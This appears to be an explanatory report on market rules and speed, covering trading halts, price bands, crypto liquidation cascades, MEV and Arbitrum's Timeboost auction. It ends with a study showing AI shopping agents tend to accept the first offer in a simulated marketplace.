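The bands did not change substantially in 2025. The main change of 2026 concerns trading at night. In April, the SEC allowed Nasdaq to extend its opening hours from 16 to 23 hours a day, five days a week (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours*, 2026). Two other exchanges already had permission for similar hours.

In August the SEC approved temporary price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They are expected to start on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the lower limit 20% below the day's closing price or the last price before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. The upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $25 and last trades at $24 before 7:45 p.m., its limits are $19.20 and $30.00 all night.

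A share that reaches one of these limits does not pause automatically. Its main exchange may halt it, and then it can't trade again until the night session ends, when the SEC expects more buyers and sellers. The market-wide halt doesn't operate at night either, since the system that monitors the index starts at 9:30 a.m. The night rules therefore rely more on human judgement than the daytime rules do, although fewer people are working at night.

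In a July 2025 poll by the exchange MEMX, 74% of the member firms that responded wanted bands during all open hours. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) also questions whether halts add anything when the band doesn't move. The exchanges plan to propose permanent rules once they have data.

### A fund that traded for one minute in six

The daytime bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary of that morning. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

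The fund's shares had lost about 8% at their lowest, which should have halted the whole market. But the official index fell by only 5.2%, because it used Friday's price for every stock that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. By 9:35, only 38% of the exchange's S&P 500 stocks had opened.

Single shares and funds, by contrast, were halted 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of those halts affected just 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but that morning they often couldn't trade both, because many of the shares had not opened and paused funds could not trade.

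One fund that holds equal amounts of every S&P 500 company traded below $50, although FactSet calculated that its shares were never worth less than $71. An investor who sold 100 shares below $50 lost more than $2,100. AdvisorAnalyst's *What the ETF Just Happened?* (2015) lists ten halts in this fund between 9:30:25 and 10:24:15, about six minutes apart. If each lasted exactly five minutes, the fund traded for roughly ten minutes in its first hour.

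The halts didn't start the fall. Funds had less than a tenth of the usual number of shares on offer near the best price, while far more people than usual were trying to sell. Late openings don't fully explain the price swings, since a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly even though all Nasdaq's shares opened on time. But repeated pauses kept away traders who could have corrected the price. ICI, the fund companies' trade association, thought the pauses themselves had worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules.

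Later evidence supports that complaint. By March 2020, two exchanges extended a reopening auction if its price would have been outside set limits, but Nasdaq did not. Funds without this protection were more likely to be paused again within half an hour.

### Selling before the door closes

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it comes, and their selling makes the halt more likely, which is known as the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a model that a halt can make prices swing more, because traders bring forward trades they would have preferred to make later.

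*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect to borrowing. In its model, investors who are optimistic about shares borrow from pessimists to buy more. This is safe while they can sell a little each time the price falls, but they can't sell during a halt, when very bad news could ruin them. So they have to sell shares and repay their loans before trading stops. The pessimists must then buy those shares, and will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

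To see how strong the pull can be, suppose the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $90, and the two groups are equally rich. The price is then $95, and trading will stop if it falls by 7%, to $88.35.

Without a halt, bad news would have to lower both valuations by $6.65 to bring the price down that far. With a halt, $1.65 is enough, because it lowers the pessimists' valuation to $88.35, and their valuation sets the price when trading stops. On the way there, the price falls by about four dollars for every dollar of bad news. (The full model also has a lower price from the beginning, because everyone knows that a halt is possible.)

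The model therefore predicts larger price swings and a burst of trading near the limit, and Chen and his co-authors found support for both in market data. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes a draft of the paper in which a halt does harm if it keeps people from sharing risks, but can help if they are mostly speculating irrationally.

In the basic version, trading stops for the rest of the day. The pull should be weaker before a 15-minute pause, because a borrower has to get through only those 15 minutes without selling.

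### Two percentage points in China

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time falling the remaining two percentage points within minutes of reopening. The whole trading day of 7 January lasted about half an hour, including the halt. The authorities dropped the rule after four trading days.

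American exchanges had run into the same problem 18 years earlier. On 27 October 1997 their first halt began at 2:36 p.m., with the Dow down 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow was down 7.2%, which closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that the limits were too low. Having them so close together, with closure as the next step, may also have added to the selling. The exchanges moved the limits to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998, and to today's levels after the 2010 crash. China's limits were very close to those the American exchanges had given up.

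Simple arithmetic shows why the gap matters. Suppose an index moves at random after it reopens, with a standard deviation of σ percentage points over the rest of the day. The chance that it falls another d points at some time before the close is about

2 × Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below x. The gap is two points under the Chinese rule and six between the first two American limits:

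| Standard deviation, percentage points | Chance of falling 2 more points | Chance of falling 6 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 62% | 13% |

With the narrow gap, there is a serious chance that the market will close even if nobody panics. If fear of being locked in doubles the size of price moves, as in the second row, the market is more likely than not to close, so the fear is reasonable. With a gap of six points, traders have much less reason to hurry. The next American limit also brings only another 15-minute halt, whereas the next Chinese limit closed the market.

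### Is there really a magnet effect?

China's experience fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Markets were already falling for other reasons, and a rapidly falling market will reach any limit quickly. Researchers can't observe how the same day would have gone without the rule.

*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier research and finds no consensus on whether price limits attract prices. One study found this magnet effect among 439 Taiwanese shares in 2000, and another found it in Korea. But in American treasury bond futures, prices tended to turn back near the limit. These studies concern limits on single shares or contracts, and traders shut out of one share can still sell others.

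The market-wide rule in the United States came into use four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time the index crossed 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that there was no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, because the index fell past 7% each time and then stopped at different levels short of 13%. For the first three days, this is weak evidence about the 7% limit, because the bad news had come before the market opened and futures had already hit their own 5% limit overnight. On 16 March the index crossed 7% one second after the opening, so nobody had time to rush to sell before the halt.

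The halt on 18 March is a better test. The index slid for two hours before it, and for most types of shares, about as many were on offer at the best prices a few minutes before the halt as in January. Traders don't seem to have been racing to get out. On 11 March the index fell by 6.07% and then turned back. Two days are a small sample, but they suggest that a short halt with a distant second limit doesn't create much of a magnet effect.

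It is harder to tell whether the halts helped. The Working Group found that second-to-second price swings soon subsided after trading resumed, and that all S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade group, also reported that selling pressure eased. But three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the first quarter of an hour is usually the most volatile part of the day, so some of the calm would have come anyway. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether so many pauses were necessary when the economy had suffered a real shock.

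Exchanges could base halts on volatility instead of a price level. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, this reduces the side effects. Traders may also find it harder to predict exactly when such a halt will come.

### Crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges operate day and night and have no common halt like the American one. Instead, they liquidate positions automatically. If a trader deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 bitcoin futures position, a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange sells the position before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down, which can force the exchange to liquidate other traders' positions.

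If the price moves too quickly, the exchange may get only $8,800 for the position. The trader has then lost $1,200 and can pay only $1,000, so the exchange's insurance fund covers the other $200. Once the fund is empty, the exchange closes the positions of traders who were winning, which is called auto-deleveraging. Someone who had bet on a falling price to protect other holdings then loses that protection.

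All of this happened on 10 October 2025. The cascade began at 20:50 UTC after news about tariffs, according to *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026). Insurance funds ran out, and several exchanges used auto-deleveraging at the same time, in what *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes as its largest use so far. One of them, Hyperliquid, closed positions worth $2.05 billion in this way during the day, as *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates from its trading records. Much of this took place in the five minutes after 21:16. (The $2.05 billion is the size of the positions, not the amount that traders lost.)

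The deleveraging on Hyperliquid came 26 minutes after the cascade started, which left enough time for a 15-minute halt. Traders could have added to their deposits during it, and the exchange would have stopped selling into a market with few buyers. But sellers would have moved to exchanges that were still open, as they did when New York restricted trading in Accenture. Crypto exchanges operate under different authorities, and no one can halt trading on all of them.

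In the model by Chen and his co-authors, the magnet effect comes from people who have borrowed to invest and need to sell before a halt. Crypto futures attract many such people, so a fixed limit might also have started the rush sooner. The events of October show how much damage a cascade can do without a halt, but they don't show how much of that damage a halt would have prevented.

Exchanges also have commercial reasons to be careful with emergency rules. In the months afterwards, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid stayed almost 50% lower, while Binance recovered. Critics blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive deleveraging. An exchange that halted trading while others kept trading might also lose customers.

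### What the minutes are for

When American exchanges introduced halts in 1988, the first one lasted an hour. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, the argument was that brokers needed time to reach their clients and get new instructions or more money. The exchanges cut the hour to 30 minutes in 1996 because technology had become faster, and today's halt lasts 15 minutes. NYSE says the halt lets investors analyse the situation before an auction helps to find a price.

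Investors can judge news only as fast as people can think about it. On 9 March 2020 they had to consider a pandemic and a collapse in the price of oil, and faster computers would not have let a pension fund's managers do that in five seconds. An AI agent could read the same news almost at once, but its principal would still need minutes or hours to check its conclusions or change its instructions.

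The return of liquidity depends only partly on people. Programs that are still running can send new offers within seconds, as they did in Chicago in 2010. But a firm whose programs have stopped at a loss limit may need a person to restart them, and a trader who is short of money may need a bank transfer. The Working Group also thought that experience from the three earlier halts may have helped shares reopen fastest on 18 March 2020.

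A reopening auction needs enough orders from people who disagree about the price, as well as prices for related assets, but it doesn't depend on how fast anyone reacts. Chicago's share index futures now restart five minutes before shares do, to provide those related prices. Before this change, traders in New York had to set opening prices without a working futures market.

In March 2020, staff in Chicago halted futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

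A market of AI agents could use much shorter halts if the only aim were to collect orders for an auction, but a halt helps only if something changes during it. In some crashes, people sell because they expect others to sell, which *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares to a bank run. Human traders may use a halt to call colleagues, find a buyer or calm down. Agents that share a model and receive no new information may return after 15 minutes with the same orders, and the auction would then reopen the market at a price as low as the one that stopped it.

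## Trading bots on Ethereum and Arbitrum

A blockchain is a public ledger, and someone chooses the order in which its transactions take effect. On the blockchain Ethereum, whoever assembles a block chooses the order, and the transactions in it run one after another. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and a new transaction usually waits in a public pool until the assembler of the next block picks it. Ethereum has its own currency, ether (ETH), and runs small programs, some of which are exchanges for digital tokens.

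Suppose one exchange offers a token for 2 ETH while someone on another exchange will pay 3 ETH for it. A bot can buy and sell the token in a single transaction, which fails as a whole if either half fails. The bot gains 1 ETH, minus a fee. If a second bot then tries the same trade, the offer is gone. Whoever assembles the block can put either bot first or make the trade themselves. The 1 ETH is an example of maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever controls which transactions enter a block and in what order. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, introduced the original version of the term and gives this example.

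### Bidding in the open

Until 2022, firms and individuals known as miners assembled Ethereum's blocks, and they generally put the transactions with the highest fees first. Bots could see each other's bids and raise their own until the block closed. On 15 November 2018 someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ETH and sell them for 0.93, a gain of 0.79 ETH or about $267. Two bots competed for it. These are some of their bids, in billionths of an ETH per unit of computation:

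| Seconds since the first bid | First bot | Second bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 25.10 | |
| 1.6 | | 28.75 |
| 1.7 | 28.81 | |
| 4.9 | 134.02 (won) | |
| 5.6 | | 133.76 (lost) |
| 13.4 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.8 | | 8,856.24 |

The miner used the bids from around the fifth second, so the winner paid only about $5. The loser paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt. Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, presumably because they didn't know the contest was over. At the second bot's last bid, a trade that used as much computation as the winning one would have cost 1 ETH in fees, more than the prize.

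Most bidding contests cost the bots less. Daian and colleagues found that winners of contested trades kept most of the revenue on average, and suspected that the bots were holding down their bids without having agreed to do so.

The fees only moved money from the bots to the miners. The waste came from failed transactions, which took up space in blocks, and from the bots' efforts to get faster connections to the network. The ledger was also at risk, because if a past block contained enough MEV, miners could profit from rewriting recent history to collect it.

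### Sealed bids for a place in the block

Flashbots, a company that studies MEV and writes software for it, made the bidding private. Its software let a bot send a miner a transaction with a sealed bid. Only the winner's transaction went on the ledger, and the losers paid nothing. By early 2021 most of Ethereum's mining power ran this software, and most of the open fee wars stopped, according to a newsletter by JonahB, Maddiaa0 and NFTtaylor. Some continued over unusual opportunities, because bot operators didn't want to reveal their strategies to the firms that received their bids.

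In 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who put up money as a guarantee of honest behaviour. Most validators let specialist firms called block builders assemble their blocks. Bots bid for places in a builder's block, and builders bid against each other for the right to supply the next block. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that bundling services also test transactions in advance and pass on only those that would make a profit.

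This rule reduced waste, since most failed attempts no longer reach the ledger. The bots now spend their money mainly on bids, which builders largely pass on to validators. But builders have gained a lot of power over other people's trades.

### Why a block is not a batch auction

Ethereum closes a block every 12 seconds, an interval far longer than needed to make microsecond advantages irrelevant. Aldridge notes that this resembles a frequent batch auction, but points out that a builder controls each batch. The trades in a block also have no common price.

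Many exchanges on Ethereum are pools of two tokens where a formula sets the price. A common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a hypothetical pool holds 100 ETH and $200,000 in digital dollars and charges no fees. Ann and Ben each want to buy 10 ETH in the same block, and whoever orders the block's transactions decides who buys first. The first purchase leaves 90 ETH, so the pool must then hold $222,222, and the first buyer pays $22,222. The second purchase leaves 80 ETH and raises the dollars to $250,000, so the second buyer pays $27,778, which is $5,556 more than the first.

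The builder also sees Ann's order before it runs. If Ben isn't there, the builder, or a bot that pays the builder for the right position, can buy 10 ETH for $22,222 just before Ann does. Ann then pays $27,778 for her 10 ETH, and the builder or bot sells its 10 ETH back to the pool for $27,778. Its profit of $5,556 is the amount Ann overpaid. Traders call this a sandwich attack. Ann can limit the damage by setting a maximum price.

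CoW Swap, a trading service on Ethereum, comes much closer to a batch auction. Traders sign orders that state what they want and the worst price they would accept. The service collects these orders off the ledger, and firms called solvers compete to fill them on the best terms. When a solver fills several orders for the same two tokens together, they all trade at one price. Ann and Ben would together buy 20 ETH from the pool for $50,000, each paying $2,500 per ETH, and nobody could profit by putting one ahead of the other. If Ben were selling 10 ETH instead, the solver could match him directly with Ann.

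Solvers still see the orders in advance, so the protection depends on the single price and on competition between solvers. When solvers can't match traders with each other, they have to use outside pools, where the order of transactions matters again. CoW Swap also can't stop bots from racing to trade with those pools whenever the price of ETH changes elsewhere.

### Searching blindly on cheap networks

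Many traders have moved to rollups, networks that process transactions cheaply and then record the results on Ethereum. Three of the largest are Base, Optimism (whose main network is OP Mainnet) and Arbitrum. Each has a single operator, the sequencer, that orders transactions and keeps pending ones secret. This secrecy protects Ann from sandwich attacks, but it also prevents arbitrage bots from seeing a price gap until the block is published, when a rival may already have closed it.

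*To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compares the bots' choice to one in a bookshop. The shop is expecting a rare book, which it will sell for $400, and a collector will pay $500 for it. Alice waits for the shop's website to list the book, then offers a generous tip for quick service. Bob keeps querying the shop's live inventory, which slows the system down for everyone. On a network with low fees, bots can afford to behave like Bob. They send transactions that check prices in dozens of pools as they run, trade if they find a price gap, and otherwise do nothing.

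Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* traced one bot that made about 350 failed attempts for each success. Each successful arbitrage took some 650 times as much computation as a direct trade would have needed. Across several rollups in early 2025, such spam used more than half of the capacity and usually paid less than a tenth of the fees:

| Network | Share of capacity used by spam | Share of fees paid by spam |
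|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet | 57% | 9% |
| Base | 56% | 14% |

Flashbots was promoting its own auction as the remedy, but a separate study supports its figures. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) attributed 51% of the computation on Base and 55% on Optimism to such bots.

A formula from *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* helps to explain the flood. The model has N identical bots that compete for a prize of V by sending copies of a transaction, and each failed copy costs C. A bot's chance of winning is its share of all the copies. The total number of copies is then

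K = ((N − 1)/N) · V/C

Five bots competing for a $1 prize send 80 copies in total if each failure costs one cent, and 800 if it costs a tenth of a cent. They spend 80 cents in both cases, because the total cost K · C doesn't depend on C. On stock exchanges, cheaper equipment didn't reduce total spending either. The incentive is similar for blind searches, although the formula describes copies of one transaction.

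*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that spam took up about half of the capacity Base added through early 2025. Flashbots estimated that it took up nearly all of the capacity added in the four months to February 2025. Etherscan and other services that index the ledger announced that they would end free access to their Base data because the volume had made it too expensive to provide.

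In June 2025 Base reduced its target for computation per block by almost 30%. Over the next 30 days spam fell by 34%, but other activity also fell, by 24%. Raising the minimum fee later worked better. The computation used by spam fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026 as Base raised the fee in several steps, although Wang and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed. In the formula, a higher C reduces the number of attempts but not the bots' total spending, so more of their money goes to the network and less computation goes into useless searches.

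Base also divided each block into smaller slices that fill up one at a time. A transaction that searches dozens of pools may be too big for the first slice, in which case a rival's smaller transaction goes first. Wu and Öz found that this drove out the bots with the heaviest searches. After all the changes, the bots that still searched blindly paid higher fees for priority, and spam took up a smaller share of blocks. A burst of new tokens in September temporarily brought in more of these bots, so the rules didn't remove the incentive to search blindly when there was more to find. From June 2025 to February 2026, blind searching accounted for 23% of arbitrage but 95% of spam.

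### Arbitrum sells a fifth of a second

Arbitrum processed transactions strictly in order of arrival, which made speed more valuable there than blind searching. But messages take unpredictable routes to the sequencer, so a faster connection gives a less reliable advantage than on a stock exchange. Bots therefore also sent several copies of the same transaction to improve the chance that one would arrive early. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that failed transactions on Arbitrum clustered at the very start of blocks, as expected in a race.

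As a remedy, *Buying Time* (2023) proposed ordering transactions by both arrival time and bid. Bots would then spend mostly on bids, and the network could use the money for its development. On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced a different version of this idea, called Timeboost. It auctions exclusive use of an express lane one minute at a time and delays all other transactions by 200 milliseconds.

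The sequencer treats an ordinary transaction as if it had arrived 200 milliseconds later than it did, so an ordinary transaction can beat the winner's only by arriving at least 200 milliseconds sooner. If the winner sends a transaction 150 milliseconds after an ordinary one arrives, the winner's still goes first.

Bidding is secret and closes 15 seconds before the minute begins. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A sole bidder pays the minimum price, which was 0.001 ETH at launch. The money goes to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, an organisation whose members vote on how to run the network. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) reports that the treasury had received 2,442.84 ETH, or about $7.1 million, by 13 April 2026. That is around $14 a minute.

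Winners mostly use the express lane for arbitrage between Arbitrum's pools and large conventional crypto exchanges such as Binance. When the price of ETH moves on Binance, a pool on Arbitrum keeps its old price until someone trades with it. The first bot to trade at the old price is sniping the pool, which can't cancel its offer as Firm A could. Timeboost sells the best chance to snipe but does nothing for the people whose money is in the pool. IEX's delay protects some standing offers, even though it is nearly 600 times shorter than Timeboost's.

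### Two winners and a reseller

Three bidders won 99.74% of the 494,608 auctions in Timeboost's first year. Two of them, the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, together won 77%. The third, Kairos, resells access to the express lane. The median auction had two bids.

In August 2025 the two trading firms paid about $579,000 for the express lane. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *TimeBoost*, estimated the firms' earnings from their express-lane trades by valuing the trades at Binance's prices five seconds later. The payments came to 54% of these earnings, or 27% if unprofitable trades are excluded because some may have served a different purpose. The bidders were good at recognising busy periods but not at the harder task of predicting a particular minute before it started.

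Kairos gets around that problem by winning the auction for the whole minute and selling access transaction by transaction, or by subscription to firms that trade against outside exchanges. On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding seriously and began to use Kairos instead. Over the next six days, Kairos won 99.6% of the auctions at prices close to the minimum.

For part of that time, Kairos faced an unknown rival. Kairos was bidding 0.004 ETH in most rounds, and the rival spent one night bidding 0.00397 ETH. The rival won only 13 rounds in all, but Kairos had to pay almost its full bid in many of the others. The price in a second-price auction depends heavily on having a second serious bidder.

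On 18 February Arbitrum raised the minimum price from 0.001 to 0.0075 ETH. During the following week, only 194 of roughly 10,000 rounds received any bid, and Arbitrum restored the old minimum. All three firms then bid regularly again, but Kairos's median bid was 0.0182 ETH, while Wintermute's was 0.0027 ETH. In a round with those two bids, Kairos would win and pay 0.0027 ETH, about 15% of its bid.

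Öz, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, found that the price paid fell from 62.7% of the top bid to 14.8%, while estimated arbitrage profits stayed about the same. Reselling therefore seems to have moved money away from Arbitrum without creating much new value. They found no proof of an agreement between the firms. Because the subscriptions are private, outsiders don't know how Kairos and its customers divided the gain.

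A minimum price that rises and falls with ETH's volatility might work better than a fixed one. In a test on bids from August 2025 to January 2026, such a rule would have raised at least 80% of the sum of the top bids. The test assumed that firms would have bid the same under the new rule, which is doubtful given what they did in February.

### Did the auction reduce spam?

*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* provides the best evidence that the auction reduced these races. It compared Arbitrum with four other networks for two months before and after the auction's launch, counting identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other. Relative to the other networks, these duplicates fell by about 0.7 standard deviations on Arbitrum, and the network's revenue from failed duplicates and the auction rose. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, duplicates fell by 36% to 44%, depending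 on which other factors were controlled for.

In the model, this happens because bots that lose the auction have less to gain from racing. The winner has a better chance with each transaction and sends more of them, but the losers cut back by more than the winner adds. The evidence is favourable, but it comes from only one network that changed its rules and covers only two months of Timeboost, well before Kairos took over.

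Messias and Ferreira Torres are more pessimistic. They found that the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell only slightly, from 13.83% before Timeboost to 12.61% in the year after it, and that 30.49% of express-lane transactions failed. They did not compare Arbitrum with other networks, so they cannot rule out general trends, and not every failure is a duplicate or a lost race. Both studies could be right if bots sent fewer duplicates through the ordinary lane while many express-lane transactions failed.

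Kairos may have added to those failures. About 41% of the transactions it sent failed, compared with 32% of Wintermute's. In one block, Kairos forwarded six transactions, and only the first two succeeded. All six worked when Messias and Ferreira Torres reran each on its own, so Kairos had apparently not checked whether they would conflict. Kairos received no payment for the four that failed. If customers don't pay the reseller for failed transactions, they have less reason to avoid them.

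### Where the bots' money went

Each change of rules altered what the bots spent money on, but only some of the changes reduced waste:

| Rule | What bots mainly spent on | What happened to waste |
|---|---|---|
| Open fee bidding on Ethereum | Fees to miners, faster connections | Failed bids took up space in blocks |
| Sealed bids on Ethereum | Bids to miners, later to builders | It fell, because most losing attempts stayed off the ledger |
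| Low fees and hidden orders on rollups | Blind searches | It rose to more than half of capacity on some networks |
| Higher minimum fees and smaller slices on Base | Fees for fewer and lighter searches | It fell |
| Timeboost on Arbitrum | Bids, later payments to a reseller | Duplicates fell, but many express-lane transactions failed |

The table leaves out spending on servers, private connections and engineers' work, because it doesn't appear on a public ledger. Bot operators may therefore have shifted some of their spending to these without researchers seeing it. Timeboost's operator also earns money from speed, as stock exchanges do from fast connections, so Arbitrum has a financial reason to keep the race going in this form.

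The bots' experience on rollups is probably the most relevant to AI agents. An agent looking for a flat or a concert ticket can check a listing thousands of times at almost no cost to the person it works for. If thousands of agents do so, the seller pays for the extra computers. A small charge for each request would discourage this, but agents that are only comparing prices would have to pay it too.

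## AI shopping agents that take the first offer

On stock exchanges and on Arbitrum, speed is valuable because the market's rules favour whoever comes first. AI shopping agents can also make speed valuable by accepting the first offer that arrives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every model tested tended to do this.

### A simulated market for meals and repairs

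Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated marketplace in which one AI agent acts for each customer and another for each business. Only customers' agents can search for businesses and send payments, and only businesses' agents can send order proposals, which list items and prices. Both kinds of agent can send text messages and fetch new messages.

The customers and businesses are invented. Each customer wants one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant, or one to three jobs from a contractor, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent knows the average price of the items and what the customer wants, but has to find out which businesses can provide it. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

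A customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V · F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra and 0 otherwise. V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. If her agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, her utility is $12. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without music, her utility is −$9.

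Bansal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller models that anyone can download. The researchers ran each experiment five times. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

When the search tool returned only the three best matches for each request, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total utility possible. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the stronger models still did better than a simple rule that ignores the extras and buys from the cheapest business with the right menu.

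### Fourteen purchases out of fifteen

The researchers then tested whether the order of search results affected the agents' choices by listing three identical businesses and changing only their positions. The stronger models chose each position about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4b chose the last restaurant 57.1% of the time and the last contractor 66.7% of the time.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. A blog post, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives the share of purchases that went to each proposal:

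| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Another small model, Qwen3-14b, bought nothing. Preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

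Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The multiple is less certain than it sounds. In the three rows where any agent chose the third proposal, the first was chosen 12 to 14 times as often, and for GPT-4.1 the ratio was only 4.5. Every percentage in the table is also a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. If one more Sonnet 4.5 agent had chosen the third proposal instead of the first, a ratio of 14 to 1 would have become 13 to 2. Still, if agents chose among three proposals at random, the first would almost never get 14 out of 15 purchases.

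The words "over quality" are harder to justify, because the paper doesn't describe the later proposals in this test as better. Gagan Bansal told the Microsoft Research Forum, in a talk also called *Magentic Marketplace*, that a business gains more from responding fast than from offering a better deal. But if three offers are equally good, an agent loses nothing by taking the first. The test shows that agents rarely waited to see whether a better offer was coming, and the harm to customers is an inference from that.

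The near-optimal results with the perfect search tool also suggest that some agents did compare prices. GPT-4.1 did better than a random choice among fully suitable businesses, which would be difficult if it ignored prices altogether. Agents can ask about prices by text before any business sends a proposal, so they may have done some of the comparing then.

### More results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues found that giving shopping agents more search results lowered total utility, even though an agent can read a hundred results far faster than a person can. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do.

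Their explanation is that agents with longer lists start more conversations with unsuitable businesses. The replies add to the text the model has to keep track of, and early proposals are more likely to be poor, so an agent that tends to accept them makes poor purchases.

This explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well. According to Microsoft, it sent over 110 messages per customer when it had 100 results, and its total utility fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. The explanation fits Sonnet 4 less well, because that model sent only 10 to 15 messages however long the list was, yet had the steepest fall in utility. Sonnet 4 often messaged businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted, so its main problem was choosing which businesses to contact.

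### A latency rent without an order book

To see how taking the first offer affects sellers, suppose two restaurant owners, Rosa and Pepe, can each make the same meal for $8. Each month, the agents of 1,000 customers request the meal from both owners and buy from whoever answers first, if the price is $14 or less. Rosa's agent answers after one second with a price of $14, and Pepe's answers after three seconds with a price of $10.

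Rosa sells all 1,000 meals and earns $6,000. For $2,000 a month, Pepe could buy a system that answers in half a second. These are his options while Rosa stays as she is:

| Pepe's choice | Meals sold | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Cut the price to $9 | 0 | $0 |
| Buy the faster system, charge $10 | 1,000 | $0 |
| Buy the faster system, charge $14 | 1,000 | $4,000 |

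Pepe can't win orders by lowering his price because no agent waits to see it. Once he is fast, he still has no reason to charge less than $14. If Rosa buys the same system, they each sell half the meals and earn $1,000 a month after paying for it. A third restaurant could join and just break even. The three would then spend all their profit, $6,000 a month, on speed, and customers would pay $14 for a meal that costs $8 to make.

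Rosa's first $6,000 is a latency rent, and spending on speed grows until it uses up the rent, as in the stock-market model. The restaurant market is worse in one respect, because an agent that takes the first acceptable offer passes up any better price that arrives later. In a continuous order book, a slow trader can still win by offering a better price.

Replying faster may also make an agent's answer less accurate. A restaurant's agent could save time by not checking whether a table is free outside. If none is free, the customer loses the whole price of the meal, because F is 0 when any item is missing.

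### A more patient agent

A customer can fix part of this alone by using an agent that asks for several offers before it buys. Unlike a trading firm that stays slow, a patient shopper usually benefits regardless of what other shoppers do.

Search theory offers a rule for how patient to be. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) gives conditions under which a buyer who can return to the best offer so far should stop once another quote is expected to save no more than it costs. Suppose restaurants' prices are spread evenly between $8 and $14, and the best offer so far is p. The expected saving from one more quote is

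(p − 8)² / 12

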